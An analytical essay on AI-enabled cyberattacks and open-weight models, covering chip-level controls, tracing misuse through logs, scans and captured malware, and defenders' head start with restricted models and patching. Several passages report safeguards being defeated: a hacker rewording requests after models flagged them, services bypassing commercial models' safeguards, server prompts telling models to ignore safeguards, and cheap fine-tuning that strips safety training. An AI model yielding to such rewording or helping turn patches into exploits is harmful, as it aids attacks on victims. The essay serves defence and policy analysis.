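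On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. In talks in July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters. Developers everywhere do distil models, usually their own, and the practice is not in itself illegal. But OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing ones.

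Sources disagree about how much the Chinese companies gained from distillation. An American official told Reuters that Washington regards it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, chip restrictions will achieve less than hoped unless developers of closed models also use the records they have to get better at recognising customers who collect answers to train their own models.

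Nobody has such records when the stronger model is open-weight. A group that can run Kimi K3 on 18 accelerators can use it to produce any number of worked examples and train a much smaller model on them. The small model would be weaker, but it might keep some of the skill the group cared about. The group would need the accelerators only to make the small model, and could then share it with people who have only a home graphics card.

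### Building rules into the chips

Gomes argues that restricting access to open-weight models pushes users towards smuggled chips, foreign hosts and private machines, where nobody can supervise them. Gomes proposes letting the weights circulate and putting the controls in the hardware instead. The central idea is to seal an accelerator in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks how people use the accelerator. Petrie and colleagues set out this idea in 2025 under the name FlexHEG.

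The second processor could prove a fact about the chip's work without revealing the details, for instance that a company trained a model with fewer than a certain number of operations. The chip's owner, a government or a group of governments could set the rules and update them later. Gomes suggests three to begin with:

- For every training run above a certain size, the chips produce a signed record of how much computing it took and which hardware did it.
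- The most capable models run only on approved installations, so that nobody can make unauthorised copies.
- Chips report regularly that they are following the rules, and lose some of their capability if they miss a deadline.

Chips without an internet connection could run on a licence that expires unless somebody renews it.

Some of the parts already exist. Many processors have a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the rest of the computer can't read or alter and that can prove to an outsider which program it is running. But most of these environments are in ordinary processors, which are too slow for large models. Gomes cites research in which data still travelled unencrypted between the ordinary processor and the graphics chip, so someone who controls the machine might intercept it.

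Gomes concedes that accelerators already in use will keep working for years without the new controls, that the plan depends on Nvidia, TSMC and a few other companies with little reason to volunteer, and that early versions may have to sacrifice either security or the range of rules they can enforce. Gomes answers that controls can be useful before they are universal, and compares the plan with the phasing out of leaded petrol, which also took years. The comparison is too favourable, because old cars gradually wear out, while attackers can deliberately seek out old chips.

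The proposed rules are also poorly suited to limiting cyberattacks. Fine-tuning that undoes a model's safety training can cost less than 20 cents, according to an experiment Gomes cites, so a record of large training runs would not include it. The ban on unauthorised copies would have more effect, but it conflicts with the aim of letting weights circulate. Counting the operations a chip performs also doesn't reveal their purpose.

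Privacy is another difficulty. Gomes lists civil liberties among the problems the plan still has to solve, although a chip that proves only how much computing it has done reveals less about its user than a cloud company's customer file. Proposals to add location tracking, such as one from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, would make the civil liberties problem worse. A mechanism that can slow down chips in hospitals and power companies would also be an attractive target for hackers.

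The plan is more convincing for agreements between governments about training. Two countries that promised to limit the size of their models could each check that the other was complying without seeing its secrets. That could slow the arrival of more dangerous models, open or closed, but it would do little about those already published.

### Smaller models and cheaper computing

All these measures become less effective as models need less hardware for the same ability. Gomes cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Hardware costs fell by only about 30 per cent a year over this period, so most of the saving must have come from smaller models and more efficient methods. A limit set in TPP adjusts for faster chips, since it allows fewer B200s than H100s, but it doesn't adjust for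 a model that needs a tenth of the computing for the same work.

Developers are helping small models spread. Alibaba released its Qwen3.5 family in February 2026 with official installation instructions, and quantized versions for private computers were available. Gomes observes that such models may fall below the compute threshold in the EU's AI Act.

In public tests, small models still fall well short of the largest ones at long attacks. Kimi K3 completed AISI's 32-step attack, but no small model is known to have done so. For now, the most capable open-weight models also need the most hardware, so controls on renting it cover the models that matter most. How long this lasts depends on how quickly developers can fit Kimi K3's abilities into a model that runs on one or two chips.

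Until then, computing power limits the number of attacks more than their quality. AISI estimated that a full run on its simulated network with GLM-5.2 cost $46, so a thousand runs would cost $46,000. Finishing them in one night would require many accelerators, and a cloud company could notice such an order from an unknown customer. But Epoch AI has found that the price of a given level of performance often falls about 40-fold in a year. At that rate, the same thousand runs would cost $1,150 a year later, and a single attempt on a carefully chosen target would cost about a dollar.

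## Detecting misuse and acting against those responsible

As attacks become cheaper, more people will attempt them, and authorities will need to find successful attacks and the people behind them. The law is mostly adequate for this, because breaking into a computer is a crime whatever software the intruder uses. Detection is harder because nobody has a complete record of how people use an open-weight model, so investigators have to combine traces held by many organisations. They can often establish how an attack happened and sometimes who was responsible, but seldom which model the attacker used.

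### Where traces remain

| Source | What it reveals | Who holds the data | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs of hosted inference | Requests, answers and account details, if the company keeps them | The company running the model | Private machines and other hosts |
| Downloads and altered versions | How popular a model is, and which versions people advertise as free of refusals | Hosting sites, which publish much of it | What people do with the file, and copies they pass on elsewhere |
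| Internet scans | Servers that answer strangers | Security companies and academics | Servers whose owners have closed them to outsiders |
| Captured malware | Requests, model names and access keys stored in the program | Victims, security companies and national response teams | Attackers who used a model only to prepare |
| Victims' reports | How the attacker got in and what was lost | Victims, police and regulators | Attacks that nobody notices or reports |
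| Criminal markets | What sellers offer and what buyers complain about | Security companies and police | Private groups and people who don't advertise |

Logs are the most informative of these sources, as Anthropic's work on its own closed models illustrates. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They found that 69 per cent of the account holders wanted help developing attack tools, mostly malware, while 6.5 per cent used the model to move between machines inside a network.

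A company that hosts GLM-5.3 for customers could learn as much about them if it kept and examined their requests. As of early December 2026, no such company appears to have published a comparable study. An attacker can divide the work among several hosts or go through an intermediary such as OpenRouter. With an intermediary, the host may see only the intermediary's account.

Download counts are a poor measure of use. Hugging Face's monthly figure for GLM-5.3 may include repeated downloads of the same file by companies' servers, while one downloaded copy can supply a whole criminal forum. The altered versions on the site are more informative. Thousands have disabled safeguards, and Casper and colleagues cite research that found some fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks. But many people, including security testers, want a model that doesn't refuse, so downloading one is weak evidence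 of criminal intent.

### LameHug and PromptLock

Where an attacker runs a model matters a great deal, as two programs discovered in the summer of 2025 show. While running, both programs sent requests to an open-weight model and executed the commands or code it returned. One used a model on a company's servers, and the other used a local copy.

On 10 July 2025 CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, received reports of suspicious emails to government bodies that appeared to come from ministry officials, according to The Hacker News (2025). The attachment contained LameHug, a program that collected information about the victim's computer and searched it for documents to steal. SSSCIP's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), a notice from CERT-UA's parent agency, adds that the sender had taken over a real email account. The attackers controlled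 the malware through legitimate servers they had also broken into.

LameHug got its commands from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder model through Hugging Face's online service. Investigators had the emails, the program, the name of the model and the text of the requests, and they knew which company had received those requests. *The emerging use of malware invoking AI*, an analysis by the cloud security company Wiz, points out that the requests had probably left a log that the service could examine, and that the service could have cut the attackers off. There appears to be no public account of what Hugging Face's records showed.

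The second program, PromptLock, was ransomware, which locks or steals a victim's files for money. The security company ESET described it on 26 August 2025. Infosecurity Magazine reports that ESET knew of it from samples on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for checking, and had not seen it in any real attack. ESET determined from the samples that PromptLock used the smaller gpt-oss model through Ollama, a free program for running models on one's own hardware. ESET thought it might be a demonstration or unfinished work.

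Two days later, ESET learned that PromptLock was a research prototype by the doctoral student Md Raz and colleagues at New York University, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. ESET had been able to tell from the samples how the program worked but not who had made it.

If a criminal had used PromptLock, victims might have recovered the same file, but no hosting company would have had a log of the requests or an account to close. If the criminal had run the model on a separate server, records of network traffic might have led investigators to it.

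Investigators could identify the model in both cases only because the programs called it while running. These calls gave the attackers little advantage. Wiz argues that they could have had a model write the commands beforehand, tested them, and put the finished code in the malware. Someone who captured that malware would have found no requests to a model and no model name.

The attack framework VoidLink shows how completely a model's role in building an attack tool can be hidden. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) reports that one developer used a commercial programming assistant from ByteDance to produce more than 88,000 lines of code in under a week. The framework was so well engineered that analysts first took it for months of work by a team. They learned how it was made only because the developer had carelessly exposed the planning documents.

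### Searching for keys and prompts

Malware that calls a hosted model usually has to contain an access key. In *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild*, Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro used this to look for unknown cases. They searched a year of files on VirusTotal and found more than 7,000 that contained keys for AI services, with over 6,000 different keys in total. Ordinary programs contain such keys too, so the researchers also looked for stored requests to models and had a language model judge whether these were malicious. This led them to MalTerminal, possibly the earliest known malware to use a language model.

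A key helps an investigator connect the malware to a customer account, although the attacker may have stolen the key. The host can cancel the key, which disables every copy of the program that depends on it. A program like PromptLock needs no key to use a local model, so only a search for stored requests could find it. Searching for keys or stored requests would not find malware like VoidLink.

### Scans of exposed servers

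Researchers can find some private servers because their owners have left them open to the internet. They send a short message to many internet addresses, or consult a search engine that has already done so, and look for the typical reply of a program such as Ollama. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but owners can change this with a single setting.

*Silent Brothers*, by the security company SentinelOne and the scanning company Censys, is the largest of these studies to focus on Ollama. Over 293 days, the researchers found 175,108 different hosts in 130 countries. They saw 36 per cent of the hosts only once. A core of about 23,000 hosts produced most of the activity, and about 5,000 were highly capable and online 87 per cent of the time on average.

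Other counts are much higher or lower because the researchers counted different things.

- Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, used the search engine FOFA to look for 15 programs. By 20 April 2025 they had found 320,102 services, 155,423 of them Ollama. The total also includes 24,531 servers running Jupyter Notebook, a general programming tool that many people use without any language model.
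- Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) reports a count from a single day in September 2025. It found Ollama on 21,100 hosts, then removed those offering more than 45 services, which were probably decoys that security researchers had set up to attract attackers. That left about 10,600, of which 1,500 answered at least one of two harmless test questions.
- insecurestack (2026), in *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, repeated a search that Cisco's security researchers had made on the search engine Shodan in September 2025. They had found 1,139 Ollama servers. In April 2026 the same search found over 25,000, partly because Shodan had become better at recognising them.
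- Censys (2026) counted more than 294,000 internet addresses exposing at least one of 43 AI tools, up from about 183,000 nine months earlier, in October 2025.

The Censys comparison is the best evidence of growth, though it covers many tools that are not models. SentinelOne's figure of 175,108 is a total for most of a year, so the 1,500 servers that responded are a better guide to how many open models a stranger could use at a given moment. Some of the servers that did not respond may have been slow.

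None of these figures measures the number of attackers. SentinelOne found at least 201 hosts with standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safeguards, but some people use such instructions for fiction or legitimate security tests. Carrier Management (2026) quotes Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne describing the use of this spare capacity as "some of it legitimate, some obviously criminal". An attacker who leaves Ollama on its default setting won't appear in a scan.

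Many of the owners are more likely to become victims than attackers. A stranger can use an open server to write phishing emails while the owner pays for the electricity. Almost half of the hosts SentinelOne found had models that could operate other software, which might let an intruder reach the owner's files or send malicious traffic from a household's internet address.

The models on these servers are mostly small. In Censys' September count, 87 per cent of the running models took up less than 10 gigabytes, and only 0.07 per cent took up more than 500 gigabytes. Kimi K3 needs 1,400 gigabytes. Scans therefore reveal considerable unsupervised capacity for spam and simple scripts, but very little of it could run the open-weight models that did best in AISI's tests.

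Authorities can use scans to warn owners, or ask cloud companies to do so. Warning owners is harder for the many servers on home connections. SentinelOne could not classify the network type for 16 to 19 per cent of its data, and concludes that nearly a fifth of this infrastructure is anonymous. This somewhat overstates the problem, because police with a court order can ask an internet provider who was using an address, though they are unlikely to do that for thousands of careless hobbyists.

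### Open or closed: what attackers choose

No developer or government appears to have published an estimate of what share of attacks involve open-weight models. Most known cases involve closed models. In one case, a single hacker used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies, according to a security firm's report cited by Lawfare.

Closed models would dominate the public record even if attackers used open and closed models equally, because the developers of closed models have the logs and publish what they find. Bengio and colleagues attribute the growing evidence of AI use in real attacks to analyses by AI companies. Anthropic's 832 accounts all used Claude, and Guru and colleagues selected them from a larger set of banned accounts because their records were detailed enough to analyse. Suppose equal numbers of attackers use each kind of model, and investigators detect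 half of those using closed models but only one in fifty of those running an open model privately. Closed models would then seem 25 times as popular.

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) draws on more varied evidence, combining activity on the company's Gemini models with its own research and its investigations of break-ins at other companies. These investigations can uncover attacks that didn't involve Gemini. But they still begin with a victim who noticed something, and the attacker may have left no sign of which model was used.

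The best evidence from outside developers' logs is Check Point Research's study of criminal forums in January and February 2026. Forum users of all skill levels wanted to run open models privately, mainly to avoid refusals, account bans and surveillance, but they were often disappointed. They estimated the cost at $5,000 to $50,000, complained that the models made things up, and talked about fine-tuning more than they did it. A seller of hacking tools called running a model locally "more of a burden than something productive" and still found commercial models useful.

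Check Point also cites a test by the makers of RAPTOR, a legitimate security research tool. Commercial models consistently wrote exploit code that at least compiled, for about three cents per vulnerability, while the testers marked the code from local models as "often broken".

These forum users had good reason to prefer a private model but still found commercial ones more productive, so the preference for closed models in early 2026 was probably real. But Check Point warns that skilled attackers leave few traces on forums, and they are best able to run a large model. The study also predates GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, and some of the models its forum users were installing dated from 2023.

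Flashpoint, a company that monitors criminal communities, later said attackers were moving from public forums to private models without safeguards, which makes them harder for outsiders to follow. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported in July that underground markets were selling custom models, access to commercial models with their safeguards defeated, and AI hacking services. The attacks on South Korean banks that autumn reportedly involved a tool running on a DeepSeek model. These reports don't establish how common such attacks are, and companies like Flashpoint sell protection against the threats they describe.

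Criminals' advertisements can exaggerate the use of private models, so counts based on them can misclassify products that rely on commercial models. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) described a criminal product called Xanthorox as a specialised model built to run on private infrastructure. Google later found that Xanthorox relied on commercial models whose safeguards its operators had bypassed.

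Many attackers may use both closed and open models. Transmit Security, a company that sells fraud protection, cites OpenAI's observation that malicious activity seldom stays on one model or platform. An attacker could have a closed model write innocent-looking parts of a program and use an open one for requests that the closed model refuses. The closed model's developer would then have logs of only the least suspicious part of the work.

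### Watermarks and attribution

Watermarks have been proposed as a way to trace a model's output. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in the model's choice of words that a detection program can recognise. A company that runs a model for customers can add one to every answer, but someone who runs the model privately can usually switch it off, which is why De Gregorio counts watermarks among the safeguards that fail once weights are public. Watermarks also work poorly on short commands, where the model has few equally good ways to write the same thing.

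Even if a watermark survived, it would identify only the model that produced the text. Everyone who downloaded GLM-5.3 has the same weights, so the same pattern would appear in text from hundreds of thousands of users. To trace text to a person, a developer would have to give each user a copy with a different pattern and trust that user not to share it.

Investigators therefore identify attackers mainly by older methods, such as comparing code with earlier attacks, tracing payments and following connections between servers, and the model used adds little evidence. LameHug used a Chinese model through an American host, yet CERT-UA linked it with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group controlled by Russian intelligence. Mishcon de Reya's *Russian "LameHug" malware uses GenAI to automate attacks* (2025) notes that CERT-UA did not give its reasons. Such judgements can lose their caveats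 when others repeat them. MITRE's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a widely used public catalogue of attack techniques, names APT28 without mentioning that CERT-UA's confidence was moderate.

### Prosecution, seizure and sanctions

Prosecutors do not usually have to prove which model an attacker used, because laws such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the British Computer Misuse Act punish unauthorised access and damage. Some countries also punish making malware before anyone uses it. In October 2024 a Tokyo court gave a man a suspended prison sentence for creating malware with the help of generative AI, although he had not been accused of attacking anyone with it.

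People who sell altered models are a harder case. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which more than seventy countries have joined, calls on members to criminalise selling or distributing a program designed or adapted primarily for computer crime, if the seller intends others to use it that way. This could cover someone who fine-tunes a model on malware and advertises it to thieves. It would not cover Z.ai merely for publishing GLM-5.3, which most people use for ordinary programming. The treaty also protects authorised security testing, so prosecutors would need evidence of the seller's intentions, such as advertisements and messages to customers.

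Police can seize the servers a criminal service depends on. In February 2024, British, American and other police forces took over much of the infrastructure of LockBit, then one of the largest ransomware groups, and recovered keys that let victims unlock their files, but LockBit had a new website within a week. A criminal service that runs an open model for subscribers could be raided in the same way, and its servers might hold the subscribers' requests. Seizure achieves much less against someone who sells the model's weights, because the customers keep their copies.

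A service like Xanthorox has another weakness, since it stops working if the companies behind the commercial models close its accounts. Google says it disables accounts and projects connected with malicious activity, but that there is no direct way to prevent attackers from developing their own AI tools.

Arrests and seizures usually depend on cooperation from the country where the attacker lives or keeps servers. If that country refuses, other governments can still impose sanctions, which freeze a person's assets and forbid others to do business with them. Resilience Media reported that in July 2025 the United Kingdom sanctioned 18 Russians connected with APT28's attacks, though for operations other than LameHug. Sanctions may have little effect on an intelligence officer in Moscow but could do more harm to a commercial seller of altered models, who needs payment services and customers.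 As of early December 2026, no government appears to have sanctioned anyone for selling a malicious version of an open-weight model.

### Reports from victims

Victims usually know more about an attack than the model's developer does. Under the European Union's NIS2 Directive, organisations in important sectors such as energy, health and banking must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, give an initial assessment within 72 hours, and normally deliver a final report within a month. The final report must describe the likely cause, but the directive does not specifically require information about AI.

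A regulator could add a question asking whether investigators had found stored requests, model names or access keys. Most victims would have nothing to report, and an empty answer would not mean the attacker had worked without AI. The few positive answers would still be useful, particularly if they reached the hosting company in time for it to cancel a key and preserve its logs. De Gregorio recommends that governments and companies share this kind of information quickly across borders.

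Consistent reports would also help correct the bias towards closed models. Public collections of AI incidents rely heavily on press coverage and mix real attacks with demonstrations. *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, states that the prototype, PromptLock, harmed nobody and records it because of what similar software might do.

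### The privacy cost of inspecting requests

Hosts could find more misuse if they inspected every request, as some developers of closed models do automatically. Anthropic's systems block activities such as ransomware development as they happen, according to Guru and colleagues. But requests to a model can contain medical questions, legal advice, unpublished source code and business secrets. A security company testing a client's network might send a complete list of the client's weaknesses. If the host stored that list, someone who broke into the host's systems could steal it.

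Inspection would also produce many false alarms, because attacks make up a small share of requests. Suppose a host receives ten million requests a day, 100 of them from attackers. A filter that caught 95 of these and wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the others would produce about 10,000 false alarms a day. Fewer than one in a hundred flagged requests would come from an attacker, and to find those, employees would have to read private material from thousands of innocent customers.

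Looking for patterns across a whole account would reduce the errors, but the host would have to keep more data for longer. Anthropic handles some requests that could help either attackers or defenders through a verification programme for security professionals. Verified defenders get fewer refusals, but they have to tell the company who they are and what they do.

The European Union's Digital Services Act forbids governments to impose a general duty on online intermediaries to monitor the information they carry or store. The ban may not protect the customers of a company that runs an AI model, since lawmakers wrote it with services such as social networks and web hosts in mind.

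A narrower method begins with evidence of a crime. Investigators who find a key in captured malware can ask the host for the records of that one account. The Budapest Convention provides for orders that make a company preserve specified data for up to 90 days while the authorities seek permission to read it. This method would have suited the LameHug case without exposing other customers' requests. But it works only after an attack, and only if the host still has the records, which some hosts attract customers by promising not to keep.

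A regulator could require hosts to keep basic account records, but not the content of requests, for a few weeks, and let hosts decide whether to screen content automatically. As with identity checks by cloud companies, the case for screening is strongest for models too large for most attackers to run themselves. Screening smaller models would mostly expose the requests of honest customers, since many attackers could run those models on their own hardware.

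## Giving defenders time through restricted access and faster repair

Governments and AI companies can also accept that a capability will spread, and use the time before it does to repair software. The developer of a closed model gives defenders access first, so that they can use it to find flaws and software makers can publish patches before an open-weight model gives attackers the same skill. For this to work, people have to install the patches within the lag between closed and open-weight models, which is about four to seven months for cyber capability. Defenders have become much faster at finding flaws, but only some of them can repair and update their systems that quickly.

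### Who got Mythos Preview first

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to offer the model to the general public. The company predicted in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that similar abilities would soon spread, possibly to developers less committed to safety. It gave early access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

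The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in video software, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The maintainers patched both flaws before the announcement.

By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found 22 in February, which Anthropic said was already more than people had reported in any month of 2025.

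In June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, each of which first had to meet its security requirements. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations had spent two months lobbying for a place. A private company was in effect deciding which banks and power companies would get a head start. Anthropic had suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be better suited to run large projects of this kind.

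Small organisations mostly had to wait until August, when Anthropic began offering them results from its strongest model without giving them direct access to it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a service in which the model scans a business customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested patches. The customer cannot instruct the model to do anything else, such as write an exploit. Anthropic was also working with security companies to build the model into products that hospitals and utilities already use.

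### How defenders prove who they are

Developers check defenders' identities because defenders and attackers make similar requests. The hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 told the models he was running an authorised test. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) reports that in more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, the hacker reworded the request and carried on.

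OpenAI started its verification scheme in February 2026, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. OpenAI wanted to get strong tools to defenders first partly because it expected capable open-weight models to arrive, according to *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). Individuals verify their identity, and companies can request access for a whole team, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* explains.

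In April OpenAI began extending the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. People who go through further verification can apply for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse less security work and to analyse programs without their source code. At first, only vetted security companies, organisations and researchers could use it. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) says the company does not want to decide centrally "who gets to defend themselves", and would rather apply objective criteria automatically. By April, OpenAI's code-scanning tool had also helped fix more than 3,000 serious flaws.

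Anthropic reorganised its own scheme in October. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Individuals and organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on systems to test them, and exploit development | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, but currently longer |
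| Specialized Access | Tests of critical systems such as power grids, and research into the most severe techniques | Organisations, for up to 25 users | None, because the US government helps to review each application |

Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. A company that wants Red Team Access must also state that it runs background checks and controls its employees' devices. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation has to be at least a year old and employ two certified testers. Anthropic normally keeps records of what members do with the models to look for misuse.

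These rules leave out some people who do useful work. An independent researcher can use the models to confirm a flaw but can't join the tier for developing exploits. Software makers often take a report more seriously when it includes a working exploit. A new security firm may have skilled staff but no way to prove it. Some organisations can't let a supplier keep their requests, and only some of those qualify for an exemption. Anyone left out can download an open-weight model instead, as Hugging Face did after its break-in.

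Verification is a limited safeguard because someone with a valid passport may still intend harm, and a thief could take over a verified account. But the developer can close that account once it notices the misuse.

### From discovery to installation

Security researchers usually report a flaw privately to the software's maintainers. By convention, they publish the details 90 days later, or about 45 days after a patch if one is ready sooner. Anthropic said in May that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took an average of two weeks to patch.

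Suppose a defender finds a flaw on the first day a closed model makes this possible and takes two weeks to confirm and report it. If the maintainers then need two weeks to write a patch and users need 45 days to install it, the repair is complete on day 73, well within a four-month lag (about 122 days). If the maintainers need 90 days instead, the repair is complete on day 149, too late for a four-month lag but in time for a seven-month one. A defender who finds the flaw three months after the model appears will miss the four-month deadline even if everyone else works quickly.

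Actual repairs to open-source software have been slower than this. A public dashboard by Anthropic (2026) counts 5,087 flaws reported to 680 open-source projects by 2 November, almost seven months after the announcement of Mythos Preview. Anthropic knew of patches for 629, about 12 per cent. The share is low partly because some reports were so recent that maintainers had barely had time to read them.

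The figures for May allow a fairer test. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches, according to the dashboard count recorded in a message on a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026), a security project. Even if all 629 patches known in November were for flaws on the May list, about 60 per cent of that list would have had no known patch after more than five months. The true share may be somewhat lower, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it and Anthropic later found many duplicates among its reports, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026). The list also includes minor flaws, which maintainers may reasonably leave for later.

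In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (June 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier called the small number of patched flaws "weird" and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. In May, Anthropic had explained the low number by saying that most reports were less than 90 days old, that it was probably missing some patches, and that maintainers were overloaded. The first explanation no longer applies to the May reports. The third has good support, since some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down, and by November maintainers had replied to only 3,635 of the 5,087 reports.

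Many flaws don't even reach the maintainers. By November, Claude models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009 as real, but Anthropic had sent maintainers only 1,862 after this review. It had sent them another 3,225 without outside review. Better models will add to this backlog unless they also take over much of the checking and repair.

Companies that repair their own code do much better. In the first three weeks of Anthropic's code-scanning service, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. They did not have to wait for a volunteer, and those that run their own software can install the repairs themselves.

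| System | Time to a patch | Time to installation | Finished in four to seven months? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A major web browser | Days or weeks | Days for most users, through automatic updates | Yes |
| Software a company writes and runs itself | Often days or weeks | Up to the company | Usually |
| An open-source program with active maintainers | About two weeks for a serious flaw | Depends on everyone who builds it into a product | Only where users update promptly |
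| An open-source program with overloaded volunteers | Often more than five months | Can't begin before the patch | Often not |
| Equipment in factories, hospitals and power plants | Varies by manufacturer | Waits for testing and a planned shutdown | Often not |
| A product its maker no longer supports | Usually never | Never | No |

Z.ai published GLM-5.3 less than five months after the announcement of Mythos Preview, and Fasano and colleagues treated that release as the end of the defenders' head start. The head start was too short for the systems in the lower half of the table.

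### Patches that show attackers where to look

A patch protects the people who install it, but attackers can study it to find the flaw it fixes and then attack people who have not yet updated. Until recently, few people had the expertise to do this, so most users could wait a few days to update without much danger.

Mozilla publishes the code of its security fixes before it ships them to Firefox users. In October 2026 Epoch AI tested whether an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, could use that code to attack the version people were still running. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that the model succeeded against all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. In each case, an attacker could read a file on a user's computer just by getting them to visit a web page.

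Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The model had up to 48 hours per version, and its fastest success took 12 hours. The $1,000 excludes preparation, and Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox experiments as a whole. An attacker starting from nothing would also have to prepare, but could then attack each new version cheaply. The researchers had described the work as a security exercise, and none of the companies hosting the model, including Z.ai, blocked it.

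The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw. Epoch AI reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, so later attacks of this kind should be harder. The researchers spent about $100,000 on similar attacks against Google's Chrome browser and failed, but they note that better instructions or a stronger model might succeed.

Keeping source code secret protects software only partly. In a test by Anthropic, Mythos Preview built eight exploits from 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. Each exploit gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine. The model also built eight working exploits from 18 Firefox patches. Epoch AI has not tried the Windows task with an open-weight model.

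Given these results, developers should change how they publish fixes. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready for users, shortening the time between test versions and general release, and not publishing several fixes together if an attacker could combine the flaws. Firefox and Chrome now update every week, but if a fix becomes public just after one update, an attacker who needs two days to develop an exploit has five days to use it before the next.

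Mozilla normally keeps detailed reports of flaws private for several months after a fix, to protect people who update late, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). But hiding the report does little good if the changed code is public. Developing fixes in private would close this gap, but fewer outsiders could check them for mistakes. Large projects such as Firefox have staff to do that checking, while a project run by two volunteers may depend on outsiders.

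### The PHP emergency of October 2026

On 21 October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by WordPress and many other websites, released emergency patches for two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. Both flaws had a severity rating of 9.2 out of 10. Alspach (2026) reports in *5 Things To Know About 'Critical' PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* that the people who knew of the flaws had planned a coordinated disclosure, but somebody leaked the details early.

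Defenders and some attackers knew of the PHP flaws before the patches were ready, and attacks began before the release. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*, reports that several security companies had already seen attempts. The earliest attempt described in InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) came four days before the release and was recorded by Amazon.

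Publishing the patch was only the start of the repair. Website operators spent the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the right update, and how to tell whether it had installed. Cisco, Fortinet and other suppliers had to check their own products (Kovacs, 2026, *Tech and Security Companies Respond to PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities*). Security agencies told operators to update at once or disconnect their systems (Kelly, 2026, *Fixes issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities*).

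It is unclear how much damage the attackers did. The security company watchTowr saw attempts against both flaws on the day the patches came out but, as Alspach notes, did not identify the attackers or establish how many organisations they compromised. There also appears to be no public evidence that the attackers used an open-weight model. The case is therefore better evidence of how quickly defenders respond than of how dangerous open models are. Even operators who followed the news needed time to find out what they were running, and a small business whose website somebody else built years ago might not have known it had anything to update.

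### What governments can require or fund

In June 2026 the heads of six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States told business leaders to prepare for much stronger AI attacks. In *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), the Five Eyes cyber security agencies warned, "The timeline is not years, it is months." They asked organisations to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, install patches faster, replace unsupported products, restrict who can log in, and rehearse their response to a break-in.

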